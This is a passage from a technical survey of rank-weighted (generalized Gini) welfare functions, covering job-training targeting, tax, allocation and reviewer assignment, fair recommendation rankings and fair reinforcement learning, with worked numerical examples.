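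Kitagawa and Tetenov prove that a lottery among people with the same characteristics is never better than the best rule without one. Offering places to half of them at random adds inequality between winners and losers, so offering places to all or none is at least as good. This comparison is ex post, so it does not count the fairness of an equal chance as a benefit. The proof also assumes that there are enough places for everyone. Lotteries are most appealing when places are scarce, and the result may fail in that case.

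The estimated rule can fall short of the best one because the sample is finite. Kitagawa and Tetenov show that quadrupling the sample size halves the upper limit on the average shortfall, provided that the rules are simple enough not to fit random noise. With single-parameter weights, the limit is proportional to $\delta$, so steeper weights need more data for the same guarantee. The guarantee does not cover maximin.

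The change in welfare also depends on who pays for a policy. Suppose four people have weights of 7/16, 5/16, 3/16 and 1/16, from worst off to best off. Welfare falls by 7/16 if the worst-off person pays 1 for their own training, but by 1/4 if all four share the cost equally. The mean falls by 1/4 in both cases.

### The job-training results

Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to data from the National Job Training Partnership Act Study, an American experiment with economically disadvantaged applicants. The experiment offered a randomly chosen two-thirds of them 18 months of access to training, job-search assistance and other services. The sample included 9,223 adults, and the outcome was their total earnings over the following 30 months.

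The rules could use only years of education and earnings in the year before the programme. Kitagawa and Tetenov left out race, sex and age because using them to decide who gets a programme is often illegal or socially unacceptable. They considered threshold rules, which set separate cut-offs for education and earnings, and score rules, which combine the two into a single score with one cut-off.

| Rule | Mean earnings | Standard Gini welfare ($\delta = 2$) | Gini welfare with $\delta = 5$ | Share offered training |
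|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offer to no one | $15,311 | $6,769 | $1,561 | 0% |
| Offer to everyone | $16,487 | $7,423 | $1,786 | 100% |
| Threshold rule, best for the mean | $16,646 | $7,490 | $1,807 | 95% |
| Threshold rule, best for $\delta = 2$ | $16,462 | $7,522 | $1,828 | 80% |
| Threshold rule, best for $\delta = 5$ | $16,153 | $7,388 | $1,835 | 52% |
| Score rule, best for the mean | $16,670 | $7,528 | $1,820 | 96% |
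| Score rule, best for $\delta = 2$ | $16,489 | $7,537 | $1,839 | 78% |
| Score rule, best for $\delta = 5$ | $16,154 | $7,405 | $1,852 | 51% |

Offering training to everyone is better than offering it to no one on all three measures, before counting the programme's cost. The choice of weights mainly affects who is left out. Steeper weights favour the worse off more but lead to fewer offers, concentrated on people with the lowest previous earnings. This is because training can raise a group's average earnings while lowering earnings at some ranks within the group. If it raised earnings at every rank in every group, offering it to everyone would be best under all of these functions.

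Switching to a Gini rule has a small benefit. With threshold rules, it raises Gini welfare by $32 and lowers the mean by $184. With score rules, it raises Gini welfare by $9 and lowers the mean by $181. The score rule that maximizes the mean has slightly higher Gini welfare than the threshold rule that maximizes Gini welfare, so the form of the rule matters at least as much here as the choice between the mean and standard Gini weights.

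Choosing weights that are much too steep can be worse than not targeting at all. By the standard Gini measure, both rules designed for $\delta = 5$ are worse than offering training to everyone. But a planner does not need to know $\delta$ exactly. The score rule that maximizes the mean is also the best score rule for $\delta = 1.25$, $1.5$ and $1.75$, and the best score rule for $\delta = 5$ is also the best for $6$, $7$ and $8$.

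Compared with the threshold rule that maximizes the mean, the Gini rule produces higher earnings between the 40th and 80th percentiles and lower earnings in the top fifth, so its gains do not go mainly to the poorest. This shift increases Gini-weighted welfare because a dollar in the middle has more weight than a dollar at the top.

These calculations consider inequality only among people eligible for the study. Kitagawa and Tetenov point out that a government is more likely to care about the whole population. Within the study, the standard Gini weights run from twice the average weight at the bottom to almost zero at the top. But if all the participants belonged to the poorest tenth of the country, their weights in a national ranking would range only from 2 to 1.8 times the average, so maximizing the Gini objective would be nearly the same as maximizing their mean earnings.

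### Averaging only the worst off

A government that wants to do more for the lowest earners could maximize the average outcome of the worst-off fraction $\alpha$ of the population, as Fan, Qi and Xu (2026) propose in *Policy Learning with α-Expected Welfare*. With $\alpha = 0.25$, this is the average for the lowest quarter. An $\alpha$ of 1 gives the population mean, and as $\alpha$ approaches 0 the measure approaches maximin.

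$\alpha$-expected welfare is a rank-weighted function that gives equal weight to everyone below the cut-off and no weight to anyone above it. Fan and colleagues conclude that it fails the Pigou-Dalton principle, because a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off person on the same side of the cut-off leaves the score unchanged. This violates the principle only if every such transfer must raise the score. The axiom used in Ebert's theorem requires only that the transfer not lower the score, and $\alpha$-expected welfare satisfies it.

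Its violation of strong Pareto is more serious. In the earlier example with four parties, averaging the worse-off half gives P a score of 4 and both Q and R a score of 5. Levelling down from Q to R therefore costs nothing. Standard Gini welfare avoids this because it takes every cut-off into account. Fan and colleagues show that it is a weighted average of $\alpha$-expected welfare over all values of $\alpha$:

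$$W_{\text{Gini}} = 2\int_0^1 \alpha\, W_\alpha\, d\alpha.$$

The measure is also useful when a programme's future participants may differ from those in the experiment. If $W_{0.25}$ is $500, no group that makes up at least a quarter of the study population has an average below $500. This guarantees an average of at least $500 for future participants if they resemble one such group.

Fan and colleagues tested their approach on the same job-training data, using score rules. The rule for the lowest quarter offers training to 35 percent of participants. Under this rule, average earnings in that quarter are $531 over 30 months. Under the rule that maximizes the mean, they are $453, which is 14.6 percent lower. Targeting the lowest quarter reduces overall mean earnings by 5.4 percent, from $16,673 to $15,773. Fan and colleagues recommend an $\alpha$ of about 0.25 or 0.3 to policymakers who want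 more equality.

The dollar amounts make this recommendation look less attractive. For every 100 participants, targeting the lowest quarter gives the bottom 25 places in the distribution about $2,000 more in total and the other 75 places about $92,000 less, a loss of about $47 for each dollar gained. The mean-maximizing rule is roughly $400 ahead in standard Gini welfare, based on interpolating between the averages that Fan and colleagues report at six cut-offs.

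The result is also sensitive to the cut-off. Targeting the lowest 30 percent instead of 25 reduces the lowest quarter's average by only $6 but raises the overall mean by $320. It also increases the share offered training from 35 to 51 percent.

Some of the estimated benefit to the lowest quarter may be due to chance. The standard errors of the $531 and $453 averages are $47 and $41, although the errors may partly cancel when the averages are compared, because both estimates use the same people. Picking the rule with the highest estimate also tends to exaggerate its performance. In simulations with 10,000 people drawn from an artificial population modelled on the study, the method overestimated the best achievable average for the lowest quarter by $44.

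Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their objective could harm people above the cut-off. As a possible remedy, they suggest accepting only rules that keep outcomes at every rank at least as high as in a benchmark distribution.

### Health and differences in need

A rank-weighted function can rank people by one quantity and add up another. The health achievement index, which the economist Adam Wagstaff introduced in 2002, ranks people by income and adds up their health. In the notation used here, it is

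$$A_\delta = \sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k h_k = \mu_h(1-C_\delta),$$

where $h_k$ is the health of the person with the $k$-th lowest income, $\mu_h$ is mean health and $w_k$ are the single-parameter weights. $C_\delta$ measures how far health is concentrated among the rich, and at $\delta = 2$ it is the ordinary concentration index.

The five life expectancies in the Rotterdam experiment, from the poorest group to the richest, were 69, 73, 76, 80 and 84. Their mean is 76.4, and their achievement index with $\delta = 2$ is 73.44. Few of the students favoured swapping the second and third figures, although the swap raises the index to 73.68.

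Ranking by income can also favour transfers that widen the gap in health. Suppose the poorer half of a population lives to 80 and the richer half to 60. With a weight of 3/4 on the poorer half and 1/4 on the richer, the index is 75. Moving a year of life from the richer half to the poorer half raises the index to 75.5, but it also widens the gap from 20 years to 22. Someone who cares about overall well-being might accept this if the income gap is large enough, but it is hard to defend as a way to reduce inequality in health.

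Palmisano and Petrillo (2021), in *A general rank-dependent approach for distributional comparisons*, set out a theory for comparing distributions when people differ in both income and need. They sort people into groups by a characteristic such as health, then rank them by income within each group. Someone in a needier group gets at least as much weight as someone at the same percentile of a less needy group. This avoids estimating how much extra income a need requires. But it can give priority to the richer of two people, for example if the needier group's median income is higher.

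### Income tax

In optimal tax theory, a government chooses tax rates that maximize social welfare, given that people may earn less when rates rise. Economists usually make the social value of an extra dollar depend on a person's income or utility, which the tax changes. Laurent Simula and Alain Trannoy studied the problem with weights based on rank. Under standard assumptions, someone who can earn more than another person before a tax reform still earns more after it, so their ranks stay the same and the government knows the weights before it chooses the tax.

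A simple case shows how the weights affect tax rates. Suppose that people's utility is their after-tax income minus the cost of their effort, and that the government returns any extra revenue equally to everyone. Raising the marginal rate at one income level has three effects:

- Everyone with a higher income pays more, which raises revenue.
- The same people lose utility, and their rank weights determine how much that loss counts.
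- People at that income level earn less, which reduces revenue.

At the best rate, these effects balance. With the single-parameter weights, people above rank $p$ have an average weight of $(1-p)^{\delta-1}$, so the marginal rate $t$ satisfies

$$\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{1}{e}\cdot\big[1-(1-p)^{\delta-1}\big]\cdot\frac{1-p}{z f(z)}.$$

Here $z$ is the income at rank $p$, $f(z)$ is the density of people at that income, and $e$ measures how strongly earnings respond to tax. The weights enter only through the bracket. When all weights are equal, the bracket is zero, so a government that maximizes the sum of these utilities sets a marginal rate of zero. With the standard Gini weights, the bracket equals $p$.

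The last fraction is often close to a constant at high incomes. If it is 1/2 and $e$ is 0.25, the standard Gini weights give a marginal rate of about 64 percent at the 90th percentile, rising towards 67 percent at the very top. With $\delta = 1.5$, the rate is 58 percent at the 90th percentile but still approaches 67 percent at the top. The steepness of the weights therefore affects the rate more for moderately high earners than for the very richest, whose weight is close to zero under either choice.

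### Weights based on income level

Official appraisal can also favour the poor without using ranks. The 2022 edition of the Green Book, the UK Treasury's guide to judging public spending, describes a distributional weight equal to the ratio of median income to the recipient's income, raised to the power 1.3. The weight is higher for poorer recipients because an extra pound is worth more to a poor household than to a rich one.

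In a moderately unequal country, the Green Book weights can be close to the Gini weights. Suppose that the household at the 25th percentile has two-thirds of the median income and the household at the 75th percentile has one and a half times the median. A pound for the poorer household is then worth 2.9 times as much as a pound for the richer one under the Green Book formula, and three times as much under standard Gini weights. If the two incomes are instead half and twice the median, the Green Book ratio rises to 6.1, while the Gini ratio remains 3.

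Araar and Duclos (2001), in *An Atkinson-Gini Family of Social Evaluation Functions*, combine the two approaches by applying a curve to each income, as Atkinson did, and then using the single-parameter weights. One parameter controls how quickly the value of extra income declines, and the other controls how much priority people of lower rank get. In the first pair of households above, combining the Green Book's power of 1.3 with the standard Gini weights makes a pound for the poorer household worth 8.6 times as much as a pound for the richer one.

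This may count the same disadvantage twice, depending on what the curve represents. If it only translates money into utility, rank weights can still give priority to people with less utility. If it already includes society's extra concern for the poor, rank weights add to that concern. Araar and Duclos also show that their function equals average utility minus a measure of relative deprivation, the amount by which other people's utility exceeds one's own. If the utility figures already reflect people's distress at having less than others, rank weights count that distress again.

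Income-level weights have a practical advantage. They satisfy separability, so a department can judge its own project without knowing what other departments will do for people the project does not affect. As Kitagawa and Tetenov note, an analyst can replace each person's income with its value on the curve and then use the ordinary method for maximizing a mean. Rank weights are almost as easy to use for a small project, because such a project barely changes the national income ranking. A department could give a pound a weight of 1.8 at the 10th percentile and 0.2 at the 90th. It would have to recalculate the weights for each version of a programme large enough to change many people's ranks.

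## Rank weights in allocation and recommendation

An analyst comparing a few eligibility rules for a public programme can score each one and pick the highest. A conference matching papers to reviewers, or a music service ordering songs for thousands of listeners, has too many options to score individually, so software has to search for the best one. Rank weights make this search harder than a plain sum does, because a party's weight changes whenever its rank changes. Two ways of rewriting the function avoid this problem.

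### Computing the score without sorting

Suppose A has a utility of 6, B has 2 and C has 4. The standard Gini weights are 5, 3 and 1 (not divided by 9 here, to keep the numbers whole), so the score is $5\cdot 2 + 3\cdot 4 + 1\cdot 6 = 28$. There are six ways to assign the three weights to the three parties.

| Weight on A | Weight on B | Weight on C | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 40 |
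| 5 | 1 | 3 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 | 32 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 | 40 |
| 1 | 5 | 3 | 28 |
| 1 | 3 | 5 | 32 |

The Gini score is the lowest of these sums, so it is concave, meaning that the average of two lists of utilities scores at least as high as the average of their scores. For example, (6, 2, 4) and (2, 6, 4) both score 28, but their average, (4, 4, 4), scores 36. If a planner can mix options, for instance by splitting a budget, concavity means that an option which no small change can improve is the best one overall. If the weights rose towards the best off, the score would be the highest of the sums instead, and this guarantee would no longer hold.

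The second form uses running totals. Let $S_k$ be the sum of the $k$ lowest utilities, and set $w_{n+1}=0$. Then

$$W(u) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (w_k - w_{k+1})\, S_k.$$

For A, B and C the running totals are 2, 6 and 12, and the score is again $2\cdot 2 + 2\cdot 6 + 1\cdot 12 = 28$. None of the multipliers is negative, because the weights never increase. Economists call the list of running totals the generalized Lorenz curve. If one option's curve is at least as high as another's at every point, every generalized Gini function ranks the first option at least as high as the second. In the earlier example with four parties, Q has running totals of 5, 10, 16 and 24, and R has 5, 10, 15 and 20, so no generalized Gini function ranks R above Q. P has 2, 8, 16 and 28, which starts lower than Q and ends higher, so the choice between P and Q depends on the weights.

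Hastings, Oren and Reingold, in *OWA for Bipartite Assignments*, use a bound that gives $S_k$ without first identifying the worst-off parties. For any cap $t$, the bound lowers every utility above $t$ to $t$, adds up the results, and subtracts $t$ for each of the $n-k$ parties outside the lowest $k$. The result is never more than $S_k$, and it equals $S_k$ when $t$ is the $k$-th lowest utility. For the two lowest of A, B and C, a cap of 3 gives $3+2+3-3=5$, a cap of 4 gives $4+2+4-4=6$, and a cap of 7 gives $6+2+4-7=5$. Software that chooses the cap to maximize the result therefore finds $S_2 = 6$ without sorting the utilities.

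This turns the whole problem into a linear program, in which the objective and all the constraints are linear:

$$\text{maximize } \sum_{k} (w_k - w_{k+1})\Big(k\,t_k - \sum_i d_{ik}\Big) \quad\text{with}\quad d_{ik} \ge t_k - u_i,\quad d_{ik} \ge 0.$$

Here $t_k$ is the cap for the $k$ lowest utilities and $d_{ik}$ is the amount by which party $i$ falls short of it. The software sets both together with the utilities, within any limits on the utilities. Włodzimierz Ogryczak and Tomasz Śliwiński published a linear program for rank-weighted objectives in 2003.

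Suppose a school has 12 hours of tutoring for three pupils who all start from zero. An hour raises A's score by 1 point, B's by 2 and C's by 4. Maximizing the sum gives all 12 hours to C, who gains 48 points. Maximin gives each pupil about 6.9 points. With weights of 5, 3 and 1 from lowest score to highest, the best allocation gives B eight hours and C four, so they gain 16 points each and A gets nothing. Raising A by one point would take an hour from B and C and lower each of their scores by $1\tfrac{1}{3}$ points. A's gain would add 5 to the weighted sum, and their losses would subtract $5\tfrac{1}{3}$.

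The positive weights in a Gini function rule out waste but do not guarantee anyone a minimum, so the worst-off party can be left with nothing if helping it would take too much from the others.

### Goods that cannot be split

Papers, houses and kidneys can't be split between parties. The average of two assignments is therefore usually not a valid assignment, so concavity no longer makes the search easy. In *LP Solvable Models for Multiagent Fair Allocation Problems*, Lesca and Perny note that the standard network-flow methods for maximizing a sum do not work for fair welfare functions, because these functions are not linear. They instead use mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers.

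Maximizing a rank-weighted function is NP-hard in general. No known method solves every case in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the size of the problem, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. When parties receive bundles of goods, one reason for the difficulty is that rank-weighted functions include maximin, which is NP-hard to maximize. The problem remains NP-hard even if every weight must be positive. Suppose two heirs place the same value on every object in an estate. The total value is fixed, so the best division under any unequal Gini weights is the most even one. Finding that division would also settle whether the objects can be split into two piles of exactly equal value, which is an NP-hard problem.

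Heinen, Nguyen and Rothe (2015), in *Fairness and Rank-Weighted Utilitarianism in Resource Allocation*, prove that the general problem with inequality-reducing weights is NP-complete in the strong sense, so it stays hard even when the utilities are whole numbers of modest size. They also test whether the best allocations under these weights give each party its max-min fair share, which is the most a party could be sure of if it divided the goods into one bundle per party and then received the worst bundle. Most of them do, but so do many allocations chosen with weights that do not reduce inequality, so passing this test is weak evidence in favour of falling weights.

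Julien Lesca, Michel Minoux and Patrice Perny proved in 2019 that the general rank-weighted problem is NP-complete even when each party receives exactly one item, a case where fast methods exist for the sum, maximin and leximin. The difficulty therefore comes from trading off many ranks at once. They also proved that the problem is tractable if the number of distinct weights is fixed. This covers a mixture of the lowest utility and the mean, which has only two distinct weights however many parties there are.

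Hastings and colleagues give a simpler proof of this second result, based on the caps described above. One of their examples has three agents and three items. The first agent values the items at 100, 50 and 0.01, the second at 49.99, 0.01 and 0, and the third at 0.01, 0 and 0. The table adds the score of each assignment under weights of 5, 3 and 1.

| Assignment | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Sum | Gini score |
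|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sum | 100 | 0.01 | 0 | 100.01 | 100.03 |
| Best for Gini | 50 | 49.99 | 0 | 99.99 | 199.97 |
| Best for maximin | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

The method finds the middle row as follows:

1. Guess the lowest, second-lowest and third-lowest utilities in the best assignment. Here the correct guess is 0, 49.99 and 50.
2. Replace each value $x$ in the table of valuations by $2\min(x, 0) + 2\min(x, 49.99) + \min(x, 50)$, where the multipliers are the differences between successive weights. Both 100 and 50 become 149.98, 49.99 becomes 149.97, and 0.01 becomes 0.03.
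3. Find the assignment with the highest sum of the new values, using a standard matching method. It gives the first agent the second item and the second agent the first item, because 149.98 + 149.97 is far more than 149.98 + 0.03.
4. Repeat for every possible guess, and keep the assignment with the highest Gini score.

Every correct guess is an entry in the table of valuations, so the number of guesses is finite. With $n$ agents and $k$ distinct weights, it grows roughly as $n^{2k}$. For 100 agents and two distinct weights, that is on the order of 100 million matchings. Standard Gini weights differ at every rank, so $k$ equals $n$ and the guarantee has no practical value. It is an open question whether a method exists in which the exponent of $n$ does not depend on $k$. Hastings and colleagues claimed to have answered it but later withdrew the claim.

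### Assigning papers to reviewers

In *The Conference Paper Assignment Problem* (Lian, Mattei and colleagues, 2017), the parties are reviewers who have said which papers they would like to review. Each reviewer receives several papers, so there are two places to apply rank weights.

A program that assigns papers to reviewers can use rank weights in two ways. It can weight the papers within each reviewer's bundle, so that the reviewer's favourite counts in full, the next for half, the next for a third, and so on, and then add up the results over all reviewers. Alternatively, it can add up the value of each reviewer's papers, rank the reviewers from worst off to best off, and weight their totals. Only the second method is a rank-weighted welfare function over parties, because the first gives every reviewer's result the same weight, however badly that reviewer has done.

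The two methods can disagree. Suppose one reviewer has a paper they value at 10, another has a paper they value at 2, and a third paper is worth 4 to the first reviewer and 2 to the second. The first method counts a reviewer's second paper at half value, so the third paper adds 2 points if it goes to the first reviewer and 1 point if it goes to the second. The first reviewer gets it, despite already being better off. The second method gives the worse-off reviewer's total a weight of 3 and the better-off reviewer's a weight of 1. Giving the paper to the first reviewer then scores $3\cdot 2 + 14 = 20$ and giving it to the second scores $3\cdot 4 + 10 = 22$, so the second reviewer gets it.

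Lian and colleagues chose to weight within bundles partly because a network-flow method can then find the best assignment in polynomial time, while weighting across reviewers is NP-hard in general. The table below shows each reviewer's total utility under three rules in their small example with four reviewers. The last column applies the standard Gini weights for four parties.

| Rule | Utilities of the four reviewers | Sum | Gini welfare |
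|---|---|---|---|
| Highest sum | 20, 16, 6, 8 | 50 | 9.4 |
| Weights within bundles | 20, 10, 10, 8 | 48 | 9.75 |
| Maximin | 11, 10, 10, 10 | 41 | 10.1 |

Weighting within bundles produced a more equal assignment than the sum did, but a Gini function over reviewers would rank the maximin assignment above both.

The experiment also used preferences from a real conference with 146 reviewers and 175 papers. Reviewers received an average of 4.2 papers from their top category under the sum, 4 with weights within bundles, and 3 under maximin. With weights within bundles, 71 reviewers got five top papers and nobody got more. Under the sum, 46 got five and another 35 got more than five. The experiment doesn't test rank weights across reviewers, because maximin was the only such rule it included. The model also treats each extra paper as a benefit, although most reviewers would rather have fewer.

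Contrary to what the theory suggests, the polynomial-time method ran out of memory and crashed the researchers' computers, while a commercial solver for mixed-integer programs, which has no polynomial-time guarantee, finished every case in under a minute. NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so a conference of ordinary size may still be able to use Gini weights across its reviewers.

### Recommendations for users and makers

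Recommendation services have many more parties, because each ranking affects both its users and the makers of the items in it. Do and Usunier (2022), in *Optimizing Generalized Gini Indices for Fairness in Rankings*, applied Gini functions to the utilities of both users and items. In their model, users pay less attention to items further down a list. First place gets an attention weight of 1, second place 0.63 and third place 0.5. A user's utility is the sum, over the list, of each item's value to that user multiplied by the attention weight of its place. An item's utility is its exposure, the total attention it receives from all users.

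Suppose two listeners both value song X at 1 and song Y at 0.8, and the service ranks both songs for each of them. If X always comes first, each listener has a utility of 1.50, and the exposures are 2 for X and 1.26 for Y. If each song comes first half the time, both songs have an exposure of 1.63, and each listener's expected utility falls by about 2 percent, to 1.47. The loss from equal exposure would be much larger if the listeners disliked Y.

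The objective is

$$(1-\lambda)\,W_{\text{users}}(u) + \lambda\, W_{\text{items}}(v),$$

where $u$ lists the users' utilities, $v$ lists the items' exposures, and each $W$ has its own weights. Enjoyment and exposure have no common scale, so the function compares users only with users and items only with items. The parameter $\lambda$ determines how much each side counts. Because the rankings are random and the utilities are averages over them, this is an ex ante method.

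Do and Usunier apply the reverse-rank weights described earlier to the items. Total exposure is fixed, so maximizing the resulting welfare function is the same as minimizing the Gini coefficient of exposure, and levelling down is impossible. The users' total utility is not fixed, and *Two-sided fairness in rankings via Lorenz dominance* (Do, Corbett-Davies and colleagues, 2021) shows that when a service recommends users to one another, as dating apps do, aiming for equal satisfaction can leave every user worse off.

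Do and colleagues therefore call a ranking fair only if no other ranking raises the generalized Lorenz curve of the users or of the items without lowering either curve at some point. They maximize a prioritarian function, a sum of powers of the utilities, which always produces a fair ranking. Do and Usunier prove that Gini functions with strictly falling weights also do so, and that every fair ranking maximizes some pair of generalized Gini functions (possibly with some weights of zero). The prioritarian function cannot produce every fair ranking, partly because it has only three parameters, whereas a Gini function has a separate weight for every rank. The theorem does not specify which weights to choose.

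### Smoothing out the kinks

Do and Usunier could not use the linear program, because its number of variables grows with the number of users times the square of the number of items. With 15,000 of each, that product is more than three trillion. They instead used the Frank-Wolfe algorithm, which improves the rankings in small steps. Each step calculates how much a small increase in each party's utility would raise the objective, finds the rankings that would be best if those rates stayed constant, and moves the current rankings part of the way towards them.

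Finding those rankings requires only sorting. Item $j$ gets a score of

$$(1-\lambda)\,y_i\,\mu_{ij} + \lambda\, z_j$$

in user $i$'s list, where $\mu_{ij}$ is the item's value to that user and $y_i$ and $z_j$ are the current weights of the user and the item. The algorithm puts the highest scores at the top. A badly served user has a large $y_i$, so that user's own tastes largely determine the list. An item with little exposure has a large $z_j$, which moves it up everyone's list.

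The ordinary algorithm may fail with a Gini function because the weights jump when two users change places. If two users are almost tied and the weights are 3 and 1, a tiny change can reverse their order, tripling one user's weight and cutting the other's to a third. The algorithm may then keep switching which user it favours and never settle on the best ranking.

The remedy is to smooth the function near ties. The smoothed function can be written as a variant of the minimum over assignments:

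$$W_\beta(u) = \min_{y}\Big[\sum_i y_i u_i + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i y_i^2\Big].$$

Here $y$ can be any rearrangement of the weights or any average of several rearrangements. The second term penalizes unequal weights, so parties with nearly equal utilities get nearly equal weights. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and weights of 3 and 1, two tied users each get a weight of 2. If one is 0.1 ahead, the worse-off user gets 2.5 and the better-off user gets 1.5. Once the gap reaches 0.2, they get 3 and 1. The algorithm gradually lowers $\beta$, so the smoothed function approaches the original.

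Calculating these weights takes little more time than sorting the utilities, but the algorithm needs more steps than it would for a smooth function. Its error bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes four times as many steps instead of twice as many.

### What the ranking experiments measured

Do and Usunier tested the method on listening data from the music service Last.fm, film ratings from MovieLens, and a network of Twitter users whom the system recommended to one another.

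| Data | Parties | Steps with Gini functions | Steps with smooth alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | about 2,000 users, 2,500 artists | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| MovieLens | 15,000 users, 15,000 films | 50,000 | 5,000 |
| Twitter | about 13,000 users | 50,000 | 5,000 |

For music and films they compared the Gini functions with three alternatives. The first penalized the standard deviation of item exposure instead of its Gini coefficient, the second was the prioritarian function of Do and colleagues, and the third was FairRec, which guarantees every item a minimum exposure. FairRec was too slow for the film data. They compared the methods on two tasks. One was to keep the users' total utility high while making exposure more equal, and the other replaced total utility with the utility of the worst-off quarter or half of users.

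The Gini functions achieved the best trade-offs in both tasks and on both datasets. At a given level of inequality in exposure, they gave the worst-served quarter of users more utility than the prioritarian function did. Do and Usunier present these results as curves, without giving figures for the size of the advantage. They had expected this result, because the tasks measured exactly what their functions maximized. A prioritarian function would presumably have done best if the measure had been a sum of powers. The experiment shows that the algorithm works at this scale, but it does not show that rank weights are the right way to balance the parties' interests.

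In the second task, the functions for users combined the total utility of the worst-off quarter or half with the total for everyone. Results improved as the worst-off group received more weight, and the best version gave everyone above the cut-off a weight of zero. That version violates strong Pareto for the same reason as averaging only the lowest earners. The task did not measure losses to better-off users, so ignoring them could not lower the rule's score.

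Smoothing clearly helped on the Last.fm data, where the unsmoothed algorithm got stuck below the best score. On MovieLens, the unsmoothed algorithm reached the best score, but more slowly than the smoothed version. In the Twitter test, each person has one utility that combines the recommendations they receive with those in which they appear. A single Gini function again gave the best trade-offs, although the alternatives also did well.

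For all of these results, the researchers estimated users' utilities from incomplete records of what people had listened to, watched or followed, and then treated the estimates as the truth. A service that knows little about someone's taste may predict low values for everything and wrongly rank that person among the worst off. The predicted values must also be comparable between users. The model is static, so it leaves out how recommendations change people's tastes and affect which artists stay on the service.

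### Later work and systems in use

In 2025, Hastings and colleagues extended the work on assignment to objectives that count only one stretch of the ranking, such as the middle 60 percent. They found an efficient method for any such stretch, and suggest that it might appeal to a politician whose voters are mostly middle class. Counting only the middle gives the poorest people zero weight, so the objective is not a Gini function and can favour transfers from them to people in the middle. The 2026 comparison of fairness objectives for kidney exchange, discussed earlier, is closer to the original aim because it covers the whole distribution of patients' chances of a match.

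There is much less evidence about systems in use. Lian and colleagues cite a report that EasyChair, a widely used conference system, maximizes the sum of reviewers' utilities. When they asked the company how its assignments work, it declined to explain. Do and Usunier worked at Meta, but their experiments used public datasets rather than a live service.

Research by Rishabh Mehrotra and colleagues from 2020 on a music streaming platform is the closest example to a commercial application that Do and Usunier mention. It used a generalized Gini function to combine measures such as clicks and listening time. The function ranked those measures and not the listeners, so a badly served listener got no extra weight.

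## Reinforcement learning in simulated environments

A traffic-light controller makes a long series of choices, each of which affects the situation it faces next, whereas the recommendation software in the previous section chooses its rankings once. Reinforcement learning trains such a controller by trial and error. At each step the controller observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward, and training adjusts its policy to collect more reward over an episode. With several parties, each action produces a separate reward for each one, and a party's return is the sum of its rewards over the episode. Researchers mostly test these methods in simulators, where they can read every party's rewards exactly.

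### Scoring a whole episode

Suppose a controller sets the lights for two phases at a crossing of road A and road B. A green light for one road lets 10 of its cars through and stops the other road. Flashing amber lets 4 cars through from each road. The table shows the scores of four policies under the standard Gini weights, 3/4 for the worse-off road and 1/4 for the better-off one.

| Policy | Expected cars on A, B | Welfare of each phase, added up | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
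|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green for A twice | 20, 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Amber twice | 8, 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Coin toss for green before each phase | 10, 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 10 |
| Green for A, then for B | 10, 10 | 5 | 10 | 10 |

A simpler method applies the Gini function to the rewards at every step and then trains the system as usual on the result. Here that would select amber, although giving each road one green light lets more cars through on both. The step-by-step score penalizes an inequality that the next phase would have removed. Positive weights therefore don't guarantee strong Pareto for the episode if the function scores each step separately.

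The last two columns differ only for the coin toss. Expected welfare scores each episode separately (the ex post method from the thought experiments), while welfare of expected returns scores the roads' average returns (the ex ante method). Half the time, the coin toss gives one road both green lights, and that episode scores only 5. Because Gini functions are concave, expected welfare can never exceed welfare of expected returns. The average over many episodes may be what matters for commuters who use the crossing every day, but it is a poor guide for an endangered species, which can die out in a single bad episode.

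The two objectives also need different kinds of policy. Maximizing the welfare of expected returns may require randomizing. If the episode had only one phase, either green light would score 2.5 and amber 4, but a coin toss between the green lights would score 5. A policy based on the current state and time step does not also need to remember past rewards, because each party's expected return depends only on how often the policy takes each action in each state at each step, and a policy without memory can match those frequencies. Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, treat these frequencies as the unknowns in a linear program, which finds the best Gini policy when the environment is fully known.

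A policy that maximizes expected welfare may need to remember the returns so far. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two parties have collected 10 and 2, and the last action can add 1 to either return. The second party should get the extra 1. If the returns were 2 and 10, the first party should get it, even though the system is in the same state.

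Their remedy is to add the parties' running totals $R$ to the state and to reward each action by the increase in welfare that it causes:

$$\tilde r = W(R + r) - W(R),$$

where $r$ lists the parties' rewards for that action. At the crossing, the first green light earns 2.5 and a green light for the other road then earns 7.5. The intermediate terms cancel, so the sum over an episode is the welfare of the final returns (10 in this case), and standard learning methods apply again. The theorem by Siddique and colleagues equates maximizing this sum with maximizing the welfare of expected returns, but what it actually maximizes is expected welfare. The coin toss shows the difference, with 7.5 on one measure and 10 on the other.

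### The policy-gradient update

The first algorithms dealt with multi-armed bandits, in which a system repeatedly chooses among the same few options without knowing their rewards. In 2017 Róbert Busa-Fekete, Balázs Szörényi, Paul Weng and Shie Mannor published a gradient method that learns how often to choose each option when each gives a list of rewards, one for each objective. They tested it on artificial data and on a battery whose controller had to spread wear across the cells. In 2020 Siddique, Weng and Zimmer extended the Gini objective to systems whose actions change later states.

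A policy-gradient method changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction that raises the objective fastest. If $J_i(\theta)$ is party $i$'s expected return and no two parties are tied, that direction is

$$\nabla_\theta W(J(\theta)) = \sum_i w_{\mathrm{rank}(i)}\, \nabla_\theta J_i(\theta).$$

Suppose that in a one-phase version of the crossing, the current policy turns the light green for A 70 percent of the time and for B 30 percent. One update works as follows:

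1. Run the policy for a batch of episodes and average each party's returns. This gives about 7 for A and 3 for B.
2. Sort the averages and assign the weights. B is worse off and gets 3/4, and A gets 1/4.
3. For each action, estimate how far each party's return exceeds its average. Green for A gives A 3 more than average and B 3 less. Green for B gives A 7 less and B 7 more.
4. Combine these differences using the weights. Green for A scores $\tfrac14\cdot 3-\tfrac34\cdot 3=-1.5$, and green for B scores $-\tfrac14\cdot 7+\tfrac34\cdot 7=3.5$.
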